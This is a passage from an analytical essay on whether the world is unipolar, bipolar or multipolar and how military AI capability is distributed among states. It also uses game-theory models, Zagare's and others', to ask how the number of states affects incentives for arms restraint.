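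On alliances, Shifrinson replies that whether states balance against each other matters more than how intensely they do it. American officials and experts regularly say the country can no longer meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and Washington works hard to enlist India and Japan against China. A state without rivals would not need to do either. Shifrinson leaves open whether the world is bipolar or multipolar.

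Brooks and Wohlforth answered Shifrinson in the same exchange, calling his critique "largely semantic". They argue that if a pole only has to influence the leading states and fight well against them, Ukraine is one, and Iran and North Korea have been since the 1990s. The Cold War would not count as bipolar, because Britain, France and later China, Germany and Japan would also qualify as poles. Every period would be multipolar, so the term would no longer distinguish one from another. They also note that in 1999 Samuel Huntington was already telling American officials to stop acting as if the world were unipolar.

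This is a fair objection to Shifrinson's wording, but their own standard is too strict. They require the states at the top to be "roughly matched", and Austria-Hungary in 1914 was not a match for Germany or the United States. Excluding it would change the textbook case of multipolarity. The Soviet Union meets their standard only because they treat it as a military peer. That is reasonable, but it means that the economic and technological gaps they count so heavily against China did not disqualify the Soviet Union. A test that requires a sustained and serious contest avoids both problems. China passes it, Ukraine does not, and Russia is hard to classify.

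C. Raja Mohan, an Indian scholar of international relations, uses an even stricter definition. In *The Multipolar Delusion*, Mohan (2026) argues that a pole must be able to project force worldwide, lead in technology and industry, anchor alliances, shape norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks to the system. In his view, only the United States can do all of this, and it has been the only pole for 35 years. He notes that it spends more on defense than the next several powers combined, which was still true in 2025, when China, Russia, Germany, India and Japan together spent about 84 percent as much. China, in his account, lacks the necessary bases, allies and internationally used currency. By his criteria, however, the Soviet Union would not have been a pole either, because it was behind in civilian technology and few countries outside its bloc depended on it for public goods.

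Mohan adds evidence from the first year of Donald Trump's second term. When Washington imposed tariffs on nearly everyone in April 2025, most large economies gave way. Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea agreed to invest $300 billion. American forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and later seized Venezuela's president, and no state could do much about it. Only China retaliated against the tariffs, restricting exports of rare-earth elements, which American manufacturers need. The restrictions brought Washington to negotiate but did not end American limits on chip sales to China.

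These are examples of influence, but Brooks and Wohlforth insist that polarity is about resources. By that standard, a successful raid on Caracas is no more evidence that unipolarity survives than the failed wars in Afghanistan and Iraq are evidence that it has ended. The record since Mohan wrote is also less favorable to his argument. He named a foreign policy quagmire as one of the few things that could restrain Trump, and by November 2026 Trump was bogged down in a war with Iran that had choked oil supplies, according to Al-Monitor's *Xi, Trump and Putin begin unprecedented summit in China* (2026).

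His exception, China, looks more important now. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that on the day Trump met Xi Jinping that month, a new American rule tightened the limits on chips, while Chinese shipments of rare earths were still far below their earlier level. Each country could hurt the other, and neither had forced the other to back down. China is the only country to have reached this position with Washington.

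### What governments mean by the words

Politicians often use "multipolar" for a world they want. Vladimir Putin said in June 2022 that a multipolar system was forming and called this "an irreversible process". According to the Stimson Center, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has openly tried to speed up the transition, which implies that it is not complete. His foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told a BRICS meeting in 2024 that "we can contemplate real multipolarity". The Strategist's *India is deluding itself* (2024) replies that the system is partly unipolar and nearing bipolarity.

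Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said that Europe should "seek to be a third pole", which implies that there are already two. Brazil's finance minister under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva called the country "too big to be choosing partners". That remark is about alignment, and it would be true of many countries that nobody considers a pole.

Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist who thinks the world is bipolar, suggests that so many people prefer to call it multipolar because their own countries would have more say in a multipolar world, and because bipolarity reminds them of the Cold War and its nuclear crises.

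China officially calls for "an equal and orderly multipolar world", a phrase its leaders have used since 2023. This is a demand about how states should treat one another, regardless of their strength. Beijing can therefore support multipolarity while its own rise makes the distribution of power more bipolar.

Chinese scholars are more divided than the slogan suggests. Wang Jisi of Peking University describes a world of "two superpowers and many strong powers", a ranking much like Ashford and Cooper's. He rejects the idea of a "G2", in which Washington and Beijing would manage the world together. In The Star, he warns that it could marginalise the Global South and predicts that China will not accept it, since "not a single other country" would.

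Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist who advises Beijing, argues instead that a G2 already exists in practice and that the two governments should make it formal, according to Orange Wang's *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace* (2026). The Chinese government has kept to milder language. After the November 2026 meeting, its foreign ministry spoke of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to AsiaOne.

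American officials have described the distribution of power in different ways. In January 2025, the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called unipolarity an "anomaly" and said that the world was returning to "multi-great powers in different parts of the planet". In the passage quoted by Responsible Statecraft, he named only China and "to some extent Russia". Trump used the term "G2" for his meeting with Xi that October. The National Security Strategy published late that year called China a "near peer".

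Mohan thinks this US administration treats multipolarity as a reason to give up the duties of leadership while keeping the power, whereas China and Russia treat it as a project to constrain the United States. IP Quarterly's *The Wider View* makes the related point that unipolar habits have persisted despite the shift to talking about multipolarity.

In November 2026, Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of its kind, which Trump had pushed for. The meeting raised fears that they would divide the globe into spheres of influence. Puel (2026) reports in *«Cette réunion marque la fin de l'hégémonie américaine»* that Rong Ping, a popular nationalist blogger in China, declared the end of American hegemony and the start of a multipolar age of "three kingdoms", though Rong's version goes well beyond the official one.

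The text the three leaders released is more modest. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four short points, on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the limits of international courts, and nuclear weapons. It does not mention polarity or AI. The closest it comes to arms control is a promise to discuss nuclear risks and proliferation.

The public is split, as scholars are. The Munich Security Conference surveyed people in the G7 countries and in Brazil, India, China and South Africa. About a third thought the United States was still the dominant superpower, another third thought it shared dominance with China, and a quarter thought other powers also had strong and independent influence. On average, more than 80 percent called Russia a great power, though Lind does not. Only 22 percent of Germans called Germany a great power, but majorities in most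 of the other countries did.

Such answers cannot measure strength, but they are relevant to a definition based on whether others plan around a state. European governments clearly plan around Russia, and Germany's rearmament is the most expensive example.

### How much of this is about facts

These scholars largely agree on the main facts. They all rank the United States first and China second, and none claims that a third state is close to either. Shifrinson does not claim that China is America's equal. When Brooks and Wohlforth apply his definition, they find many poles, as he might. The two camps can reproduce each other's answers by swapping definitions, which is a good sign that definitions account for most of the dispute.

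Most of the remaining factual questions concern China, including the size of its economy. Brooks and Wohlforth cite research by the economist Luis Martinez, who used satellite images of lights at night to estimate that Chinese growth in recent decades was about a third lower than the official figures. Even if the whole economy were a third smaller than reported, China's composite ratio at purchasing power would fall from 45 percent to about 20, still far above the 8 percent at the bottom of the historical range.

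A more important question is how long China would need to build forces with global reach. If it needs decades, the view that there is still one pole will keep its best evidence until then. But if AI or cheap weapons make large ships and aircraft easier to destroy, counting American equipment will become a poorer way to predict who would win a war.

The choice between two poles and many depends less on new facts than on whether states far behind China should be called poles. Bilahari Kausikan, a former head of Singapore's foreign ministry who replied to Brooks and Wohlforth alongside Shifrinson, would lower the standard enough to include any state that controls an important resource or plays a significant international role. That standard is too low for a theory of world politics, but it is close to the test of which states matter for a rule on a particular weapon.

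| View | What it counts | Where it sets the bar | New fact that would change its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pole (Brooks and Wohlforth) | Global military reach, profits and royalties from technology, alliances | Rough equality with the strongest state | China builds comparable global forces, or Washington abandons its alliances |
| One pole (Mohan) | The same, plus currency, norms and public goods | Ability to shape the whole system in every respect | China gains distant bases, major allies and a global currency |
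| Two poles (Lind) | GDP, composite ratio, military spending and personnel | The bottom of the normal range for past great powers, on every test | Russia or India passes all the tests and stays there |
| Two superpowers and many strong powers (Wang Jisi) | National strength and alliance blocs | Bipolarity requires two rival blocs | China forms a bloc of formal allies |
| More than one pole (Shifrinson) | Economy, geography, nuclear weapons, diplomacy, adequate technology | Enough strength to affect leading states' plans and fight them well | The United States proves able to meet all its commitments at once |
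| Many poles, two well ahead (Stimson Center) | Many economic, military and social measures together | No fixed bar | Second-rank powers lose ground steadily to the top two |

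## Which states hold military AI capability

Military AI depends on advanced chips, the data centers that house them, the models trained there, and the drones and staff software that armed forces use. The number of states that hold each varies widely. American companies design nearly all leading AI chips, and one Taiwanese company makes them. Armies with modest budgets, however, already fly drones that can steer themselves into a target.

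### The measure, tried on computing capacity

A list of every state that owns some AI chips would be long and misleading, because most of them own very few. The effective number of holders corrects for this by giving large holders more weight:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament. The formula gives exactly 2 when two states hold half each. It gives about 1.2 when one state holds 90 percent and ten others hold 1 percent each, even though eleven states have a share.

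Computing capacity, or compute, is a good example because recent estimates are available. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings by a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives shares from October 2026 based on customs records and production data. Of the AI compute installed since 2022, 72 percent ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself, and the remaining 18 percent in other countries.

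The effective number is just under two, however the remaining 18 percent is divided. The American share squared is 0.518 and the Chinese share squared is 0.010. If many small holders divide the remainder, their squares add almost nothing, so the sum is about 0.53 and the effective number is 1.9. If a single state held all of it, the sum would be 0.56 and the effective number 1.8.

An effective number near two can describe two unequal holders, since shares of 60 and 40 percent give 1.9. It needs to be reported with the gap between the second holder and the third. In compute, China is far behind the United States but well ahead of the next state. The whole European Union has less than 5 percent, less than half of China's share, according to MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of Epoch's data.

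These shares are rough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at about 15 percent in March 2025, but its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify. Customs records may also miss smuggled chips or credit them to the wrong country. The effective number is not very sensitive to these errors, and would still be between 1.8 and 1.9 if China's share were 15 percent instead of 10.

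Another country could take third place. In 2025, Epoch AI listed planned data center sites of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3 in South Korea and 1 each in France and India. Plans on this scale are often scaled back or delayed. American companies would also help operate the Emirati campus, so a data center's location may not show who controls it.

### One Chinese site and one American site

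How much compute a country can put in one place matters for training the largest models, but national totals don't show this. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared it with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

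Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images and worked out how much heat they could remove. From this they calculated that the computers had 286 megawatts of power available in four buildings, three of which were already running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the buildings held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 76 percent of the work of an Nvidia H100, the usual unit for comparing chips, while Nvidia's newer B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100.

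Horinger has an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

The largest US site has about 14 times the computing power of China's largest, Horinger, which is twice the ratio between the national totals. Still, 7 percent of the largest site's computing power may be enough to train a strong model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, not counting the experiments that precede a run. If that ratio still holds, Horinger has roughly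 70 percent of what the largest run needs. China may be at a greater disadvantage in the other work that needs chips at the same time, such as experiments and serving users.

### Chips

China trails the United States in AI compute mostly because it lacks chips, not buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that by the end of 2026 the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data centers of every kind and China more than 24. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14. By this measure China has 43 percent of the American level, compared with 14 percent in AI compute, and the effective number of holders is at least 3. The comparison is rough because published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of fifteen.

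Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Counting only these two companies, the effective number of states that design advanced chips is below 1.1. Including other American designers, such as Google and Amazon, brings it closer to 1. China is second, and no third state has a measurable share.

Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. China is only starting to make it in quantity. Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Multiplying the two implies that without foreign memory, Huawei's computing output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei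 shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

Chip manufacturing is just as concentrated, but in Taiwan. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI (2026), so the effective number of states is again close to 1. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

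### Frontier models and open weights

Nobody publishes national shares of frontier capability, so the best substitute is Epoch's count of notable models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives forty American models, fifteen Chinese and three European for 2024, for an effective number of 1.8. Of all the layers, this one comes closest to a true two-state pattern.

When AI models are weighted by the computing used to train them, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total, according to Poleg, who charted Epoch's database as of August 2026. A simple count of models would give minor and major releases equal weight.

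China is strongest in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best of these are now Chinese, with Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the latest. They are some months behind the best closed American models. An army can run such a model on its own computers without an internet connection, and the developer cannot switch it off.

Open weights raise a serious objection to the two-state view, and for the use of models the objection is largely right. Anyone can download a model a few months behind the best, so the number of states that can use one depends more on who has the hardware than on who trained it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, finds that 32 countries host data centers suited to advanced AI, while more than 150 have none. Thirty-two is a fair guess at how many states could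 run a large model at scale on their own soil.

Smaller models spread to more states because they need less hardware. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A model the size of OLMo fits on a single server, which almost any defense ministry can buy.

A state that relies on downloading open-weight models gets only what American and Chinese developers choose to release, and those developers could stop releasing them. Downloading a model does not give a state the ability to make the next one. So far the open models also depend on American hardware. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, examined its 4,000 most downloaded models in May 2026 for *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. It found that many American and Chinese developers had trained on Nvidia chips,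 and that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only notable laboratory that had disclosed training on Huawei's. Others, including DeepSeek, reportedly use Huawei chips for training without disclosing it.

### Fielded systems

Far more states have fielded military AI than can train a frontier model. The best-known cases come from the war in Ukraine. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones to the edges of air bases deep inside Russia and attacked the bombers parked there. According to the service, drones that lost contact with their pilots used AI to continue along a planned route and detonated automatically at the target.

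That same month, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Its computer was an Nvidia module on a Chinese-made board. Both accounts come from one side in a war, and neither shows how often software rather than a person made the final choice. The V2U's module is a cheap commercial product, far less powerful than the chips that Washington tries to keep from China. Export controls that hold back Huawei's data centers have done little to stop drones from recognizing targets.

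In the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India used the Israeli-made Harop, which circles over an area and can dive at a radar by following its signal, with or without an operator's help. Israel had sold earlier versions of this technology for years, which shows that autonomous targeting can work without modern AI if the target is easy to recognize. Indian officers said that Pakistan had sent several hundred drones, some of them Turkish.

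Turkey matters mainly as an exporter. Its largest drone maker, Baykar, has sold the TB2 drone to more than thirty countries, though human operators choose its targets. In a November 2025 test, Baykar's uncrewed jet, the Kizilelma, shot down a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile. Few countries have anything comparable.

The evidence that Iran has military AI capability is weaker. Its Shahed-136 flies automatically to coordinates set before launch and does not choose its target. Ukrainian officers reported finding versions in 2025 with a camera and an Nvidia computer, but Russia also builds Shaheds and may have added them. The basic design has spread even to Iran's main adversary, the United States, which in December 2025 deployed to the Middle East a squadron of cheap attack drones modeled on the Shahed.

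Decision-support systems have spread less evenly than drones because the most capable systems need large models and data centers. Segal notes that American forces used Anthropic's Claude model to support operations in Iran. NATO uses Palantir's Maven. Israel built its own programs for generating targets in Gaza, but the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that its military had also greatly increased its use of Microsoft and OpenAI services. Several states with documented systems of this kind depend on American companies for at least part of them.

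No one publishes national shares of fielded military AI, and counting systems would be hard because two drones may differ only in their software. Military budgets are a crude substitute. With SIPRI's figures for 2025, the effective number of holders is between five and seven, depending on whether the American share of world spending is two-fifths or a third. Budgets probably understate how widely the capability is spread, because they give little weight to Ukraine and Iran, which have both influenced drone warfare far out of proportion to their spending.

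| Layer | Best recent figures | Effective number of holders | Second compared with third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Huawei's output under 4% of Nvidia's | Below 1.1 | China second, no measurable third |
| Chip manufacture | Almost all leading AI chips made in Taiwan | About 1 | No reliable shares |
| Computing capacity | US 72%, China about 10%, others 18% | 1.8–1.9 | China over twice the whole EU |
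| Notable models, 2024 | US 40, China 15, Europe 3 | 1.8 | China 5 times the whole of Europe |
| Use of open-weight models | 32 countries with suitable data centers | Not measurable, perhaps 32 at scale | Not measurable |
| Fielded systems | Military budgets as a stand-in | 5–7, probably more | China 1.75 times Russia |

The common claim that only the United States and China lead in frontier AI, while many states have AI on the battlefield, holds up fairly well. However, the two countries are close only in models. The United States is far ahead of China in compute, and each stage of chip production has one leading state. On the battlefield, drones with some autonomy have spread widely, but the most advanced decision support still depends on the companies that lead in frontier AI.

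### Does China trail too far to be a second pole?

China is much closer to the United States on ordinary measures of power than in AI hardware. Its GDP is 64 percent of the American figure at market rates and its military spending is 35 percent, but its AI compute is only about 14 percent. China's six leading AI firms also earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

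Some of the compute China has is also insecure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. Grunewald (2026) concludes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips Chinese companies rent in other countries together probably make up almost half of China's compute. Foreign owners could cut off access to the rented chips in a crisis.

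Forecasts differ on whether the gap will widen. Epoch's figures for Huawei suggest it will, unless China gets foreign memory or more smuggled chips. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes China's share of world compute will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031. American policy could change the gap faster than Chinese industry could. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

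Chinese companies are building as fast as their supply of chips allows. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, not train them. James (2026) reported that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. A gigawatt is more than three times the power capacity of the four buildings at Horinger, but power capacity is a poor guide to a data center's computing until its racks are full.

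China is therefore a distant second in AI hardware, but it is still a pole. Other states must plan around it because its models are only months behind, despite using a small fraction of the compute. Most military uses also don't need the best model. A slightly worse targeting aid that runs on secure local servers may be more useful to a general than a better one that a foreign company controls. If the largest systems begin to improve themselves, Segal expects followers to fall further behind, which would make the hardware gap matter more. Even then, no third state is positioned to replace China.

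### Whether chip-making states hold a veto

Taiwan and the Netherlands seem to have more power over AI than their size suggests. If Taiwan's TSMC stopped making advanced chips or the Dutch company ASML stopped selling its chipmaking machines, no country could soon replace them. In June 2026, Taiwan was weighing a ban on AI chip exports to all of China, with criminal penalties (James, 2026, *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*). Since 2019, the Dutch government has refused to license exports of ASML's most advanced machines to China.

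In both cases, though, the policy followed pressure from Washington or talks with it. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defense, and ASML's machines contain American components, which gives Washington legal leverage over their sale. Either government seems much less likely to refuse to supply the Americans. They therefore share with the United States a veto over China's progress, but they have no general veto over AI.

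It also matters whether a government controls a company or only hosts its factory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements and record where companies are headquartered and where they operate. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one is on Swiss soil. Vietnam has four positions on its territory, and its own firms hold one. Neither a headquarters nor a factory by itself means that the government is in control.

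The same difference affects the United States. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) uses industry figures to show that American chipmakers buy 95 percent of their equipment and materials from companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan, but only 68 percent comes from factories in those places. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5 percent comes from China, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. China therefore also has a veto over chip production. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so it would probably suffer more from a general breakdown.

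A chip veto works slowly and only on the most advanced chips. It limits how many new data centers a rival can build but does not affect chips already installed, and smuggling weakens it. It has even less effect on drones, which use older and more widely available chips.

### Private laboratories

Companies own most AI capability, whereas in the Cold War governments owned the weapons and most of the laboratories that designed them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The largest known public-sector machine, El Capitan at an American weapons laboratory, had 22 percent of the performance of the largest private one.

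At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Even if the five held equal amounts, the effective number of owners, a measure that gives larger owners more weight, could not exceed ten. Most of that compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, although Epoch AI expects the laboratories' share to grow. A few companies could therefore decide how much AI capability an armed force can get, and how quickly.

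Companies can refuse a government, including their own, though their own government has more ways to retaliate. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, while US forces were still using Claude in Iran. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit's access to some of its services after press reports that the unit used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

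Segal goes further, describing the laboratories as "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". That fairly describes their influence, but they cannot sign a treaty, and the leading ones are all subject to American or Chinese law. A rule would therefore need the cooperation of more organizations, but not of more states. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to speed civilian technology into the armed forces, leaves its companies less room to refuse to cooperate. Either country's promises about military AI may therefore depend on its companies. American companies can openly resist such promises, while outsiders rarely see Chinese companies' disagreements.

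## How the number of parties changes the incentive to hold back

A limit on the most capable AI models might need only American and Chinese consent, while a limit on drones with some autonomy would need the consent of dozens of states. Adding parties to an agreement has two opposing effects on each state's incentive to hold back. It gives each state more reason to free-ride, which means benefiting from the others' restraint while continuing to arm. But it also reduces concern about a rival's gains, which is greater when there are only two parties because each watches the other more closely. Either one may then turn down a deal that benefits both because it benefits the rival more.

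### Two states, then three

Theorists usually explain free-riding with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if they both confess than if they both stay quiet.

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to arm. Each scores 0 if both arm and 0.5 if both hold back. If only one arms, it scores 0.75 and the other scores −0.25. Arming adds 0.25 to a state's score whatever the other does, so both arm and each scores 0 instead of 0.5.

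Unlike the suspects, governments face the same choice year after year, so each can arm when the other arms and hold back when the other does, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two rivals that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows that an attack would put its own at risk. The threat of retaliation works only if both sides care enough about the future.

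Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, adds a third state and assumes that each sees the other two as potential enemies. The scores are:

| | Each state that holds back | Each state that arms |
|---|---|---|
| All three hold back | 1 | – |
| Two hold back | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| One holds back | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| None holds back | – | 0 |

These numbers come from a simple assumption about costs and benefits. A state that holds back bears a cost of 1, which might be a weaker sense of security or trouble with its own arms industry. Its restraint produces a benefit of 2, such as lower tension or a smaller risk of war. All three states share that benefit equally, including any that arm. The ratio of benefit to cost, r, is therefore 2. When k out of n states hold back, the scores are:

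holding back = rk/n − 1

arming = rk/n

If all three states hold back, the total benefit is 6 and each state's share is 2, which leaves each with 1 after subtracting its cost of 1. If two hold back, the total is 4 and each share is 4/3. The two restrained states are left with 1/3 each, while the third has no cost and keeps the full 4/3. A state that holds back alone receives a share of 2/3, which leaves it with −1/3 after its cost. If no state holds back, there are no benefits or costs.

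A state gains 1/3 by arming, whatever the others do, because it avoids the loss of 1 from holding back and gives up only its own 2/3 share of the benefit.

Zagare then allows the states to form coalitions. If State A announces that it will arm, B and C get their highest joint score, 2/3, by both holding back. Their joint score falls to 1/3 if one of them cheats and to 0 if both arm. But a state that cheats alone raises its own score from 1/3 to 2/3. The agreement between B and C is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, as is an agreement among all three. This is why Zagare thinks a third state makes the problem much harder.

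### How large a coalition has to be

If m states hold back and all the others arm, each of the m scores rm/n − 1. That is above zero only if

m > n/r

Zagare uses Norman Schofield's 1975 term "cooperative coalition" for a group whose members are better off restraining themselves together even if no others do. The table compares groups of two, three and ten states at two values of r.

| States | Gain from arming, r = 2 | Smallest coalition that gains, r = 2 | Gain from arming, r = 1.5 | Smallest coalition that gains, r = 1.5 |
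|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.85 | 7 |

At r = 2, two states are on the borderline of a dilemma, because each gets back from its own restraint exactly what it gives up. Adding a third state creates a dilemma. With ten states, each gets back only a fifth of what it gives up, and at least six have to hold back together before those holding back gain anything. Universal restraint is worth r − 1 to each state whatever the size of the group, but in a larger group each state receives a smaller share of the benefit from its own restraint.

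If the ratio r is larger than the number of states n, each state gains by holding back alone and needs no agreement. The ratio must be above 2 when there are two states and above 10 when there are ten.

Real states differ in size, and the same algebra can account for this. Each unit the members of a coalition give up produces r units of benefit, so the coalition gains when its members together receive more than 1/r of the benefits. A very large state may receive that much by itself. Zagare mentions this as one explanation of why the United States has spent a larger share of its income than others on NATO and the United Nations.

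The distribution of power therefore matters more than the number of states. The United States and China account for roughly half of the world's military spending. If states benefited from restraint in proportion to their spending, the two could gain from a deal with each other once the ratio r was a little above 2, however many small states stayed outside. At the same ratio in a world of ten equal powers, five would have to sign.

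### Whether the benefits are really divided

Zagare's formula assumes that states divide a fixed benefit, so each state's share shrinks when another joins. Security often isn't divided this way. If a state gives up a weapon that can reach all the others, they all become safer, and one state's gain doesn't reduce another's.

Suppose instead that each restrained state produces a benefit of 2/3 for every state, including itself, however many there are. With three states, the scores are the same as Zagare's. With ten, universal restraint gives each state a score of 5.7 instead of 1, but a state still gains only 1/3 by arming, so the agreement becomes more valuable while the temptation to cheat stays the same. A coalition of two is also still enough for both members to gain.

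Which version fits better depends on the weapon. A ship can be in only one place, so a state with nine rivals has to split its fleet among them, and each rival benefits only a little if the state scraps one ship. But a state can copy a targeting program at almost no cost and use it on every border at once, although it still has to divide up the drones that carry it.

Free-riding is a much smaller problem when most of an agreement's benefit goes to the states that have joined it. If two governments promise not to interfere with each other's nuclear warning systems, outsiders get a safer world but no protection for their own systems. Either government can withdraw its promise if the other breaks it.

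In experiments that Zagare reviews, people cooperated less in three-person dilemmas than in two-person ones, and less still as researchers added players. But Bonacich, Shure, Kahan and Meeker found in 1976 that group size had no simple effect. Larger groups cooperated more often if the difference between what everyone got when all cooperated and when all defected grew faster than the group. That difference stays the same in Zagare's formula, but it grows quickly if states don't have to divide the benefit. The experiments therefore suggest that the way benefits spread matters at least as much as the number of players. They are weaker evidence of how large the effects would be among governments, which have far more at stake and far more time to negotiate.

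### How a coalition can grow

In Schofield's most hopeful result, a cooperative coalition can grow until it includes everyone. In the three-state game, two restrained states score 1/3 each and the outsider scores 4/3 by arming, for a total of 2. If the outsider joins, the total rises to 3. The two restrained states can therefore offer it 5/3, more than it gets by arming, and still keep 2/3 each. Any offer between 4/3 and 7/3 makes all three better off.

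The founders need something they can transfer, such as money, technology or promises about where they will station forces. Zagare sees something like this process in the naval conferences of the 1920s and 1930s. But Schofield's model does not predict how the members will divide the gains, and the division matters. In the example, the last state to join gets 5/3 while each founder gets 2/3, so every state would like the other two to go first.

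The founding pair also has to form, even though each member would do better by arming. Zagare suggests that a severe shock could drive two states together, at least for a time. Zagare considers the conditions for ending a race among several powers "generally quite restrictive" without a shock or a very large state.

Negotiators can make cooperation more likely by raising r. In a three-state game, no pair can gain unless r is above 1.5, but a better-designed agreement may increase the benefits or reduce the burden of complying. Zagare thinks this explains several successful multilateral treaties. States had a strong common interest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, while the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 required them to give up very little. A treaty may therefore have many signatories only because it required little of them.

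Majority support does not guarantee restraint either. Russell Hardin showed in 1971 that, with a few exceptions, universal restraint would win a vote against any other outcome in a dilemma with three or more players. A vote between universal restraint and one state arming alone would tie in a two-player game, but in Zagare's three-player game, two states would vote for restraint. But the state that wants to arm can ignore the result unless an organisation can enforce it.

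### Why larger groups are harder to hold together

The threat of retaliation can also sustain restraint in a larger group, but each member has to care more about the future. Suppose r = 1.5 and all states will arm permanently if any one of them cheats. Two states will both hold back if they value next year's score at least one-third as much as this year's. Three states must value it half as much, and ten must value it 63 percent as much. The requirement rises with the size of the group but never exceeds two-thirds.

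By this calculation, a larger number of states does not by itself make an agreement impossible. But the calculation assumes that every state detects cheating at once and punishes it. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, explains why both become less likely as the number of states rises.

Negotiation becomes more complicated with more states. Two states have one relationship to manage, three have three, and ten have 45. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, in which Washington and Moscow coordinated under extreme pressure, with 1914, when governments had to work out which states mattered and what each wanted.

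A larger group is also more likely to include an unreliable member, such as a government that cares little about the future, cannot control its own armed forces, or cannot tell whether others are complying. For example, if each member independently has a 5 percent chance of breaking an agreement in a given year, the chance that no member breaks it that year is about 90 percent with two members and 60 percent with ten.

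Punishing violators is the hardest part of maintaining restraint in a larger group. Between two states, retaliation hurts only the one that cheated. If a state in a group of ten responds to one violator by building more weapons, it may threaten the eight that kept their word, and some of them may start arming too. Oye warns that in larger groups, answering defection with defection can spread it instead of containing it.

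An institution can help by defining violations clearly and organising a response against the violator alone. Denying the violator advanced chips suits this purpose better than building a new missile force, which is much harder to direct at one state without threatening the rest.

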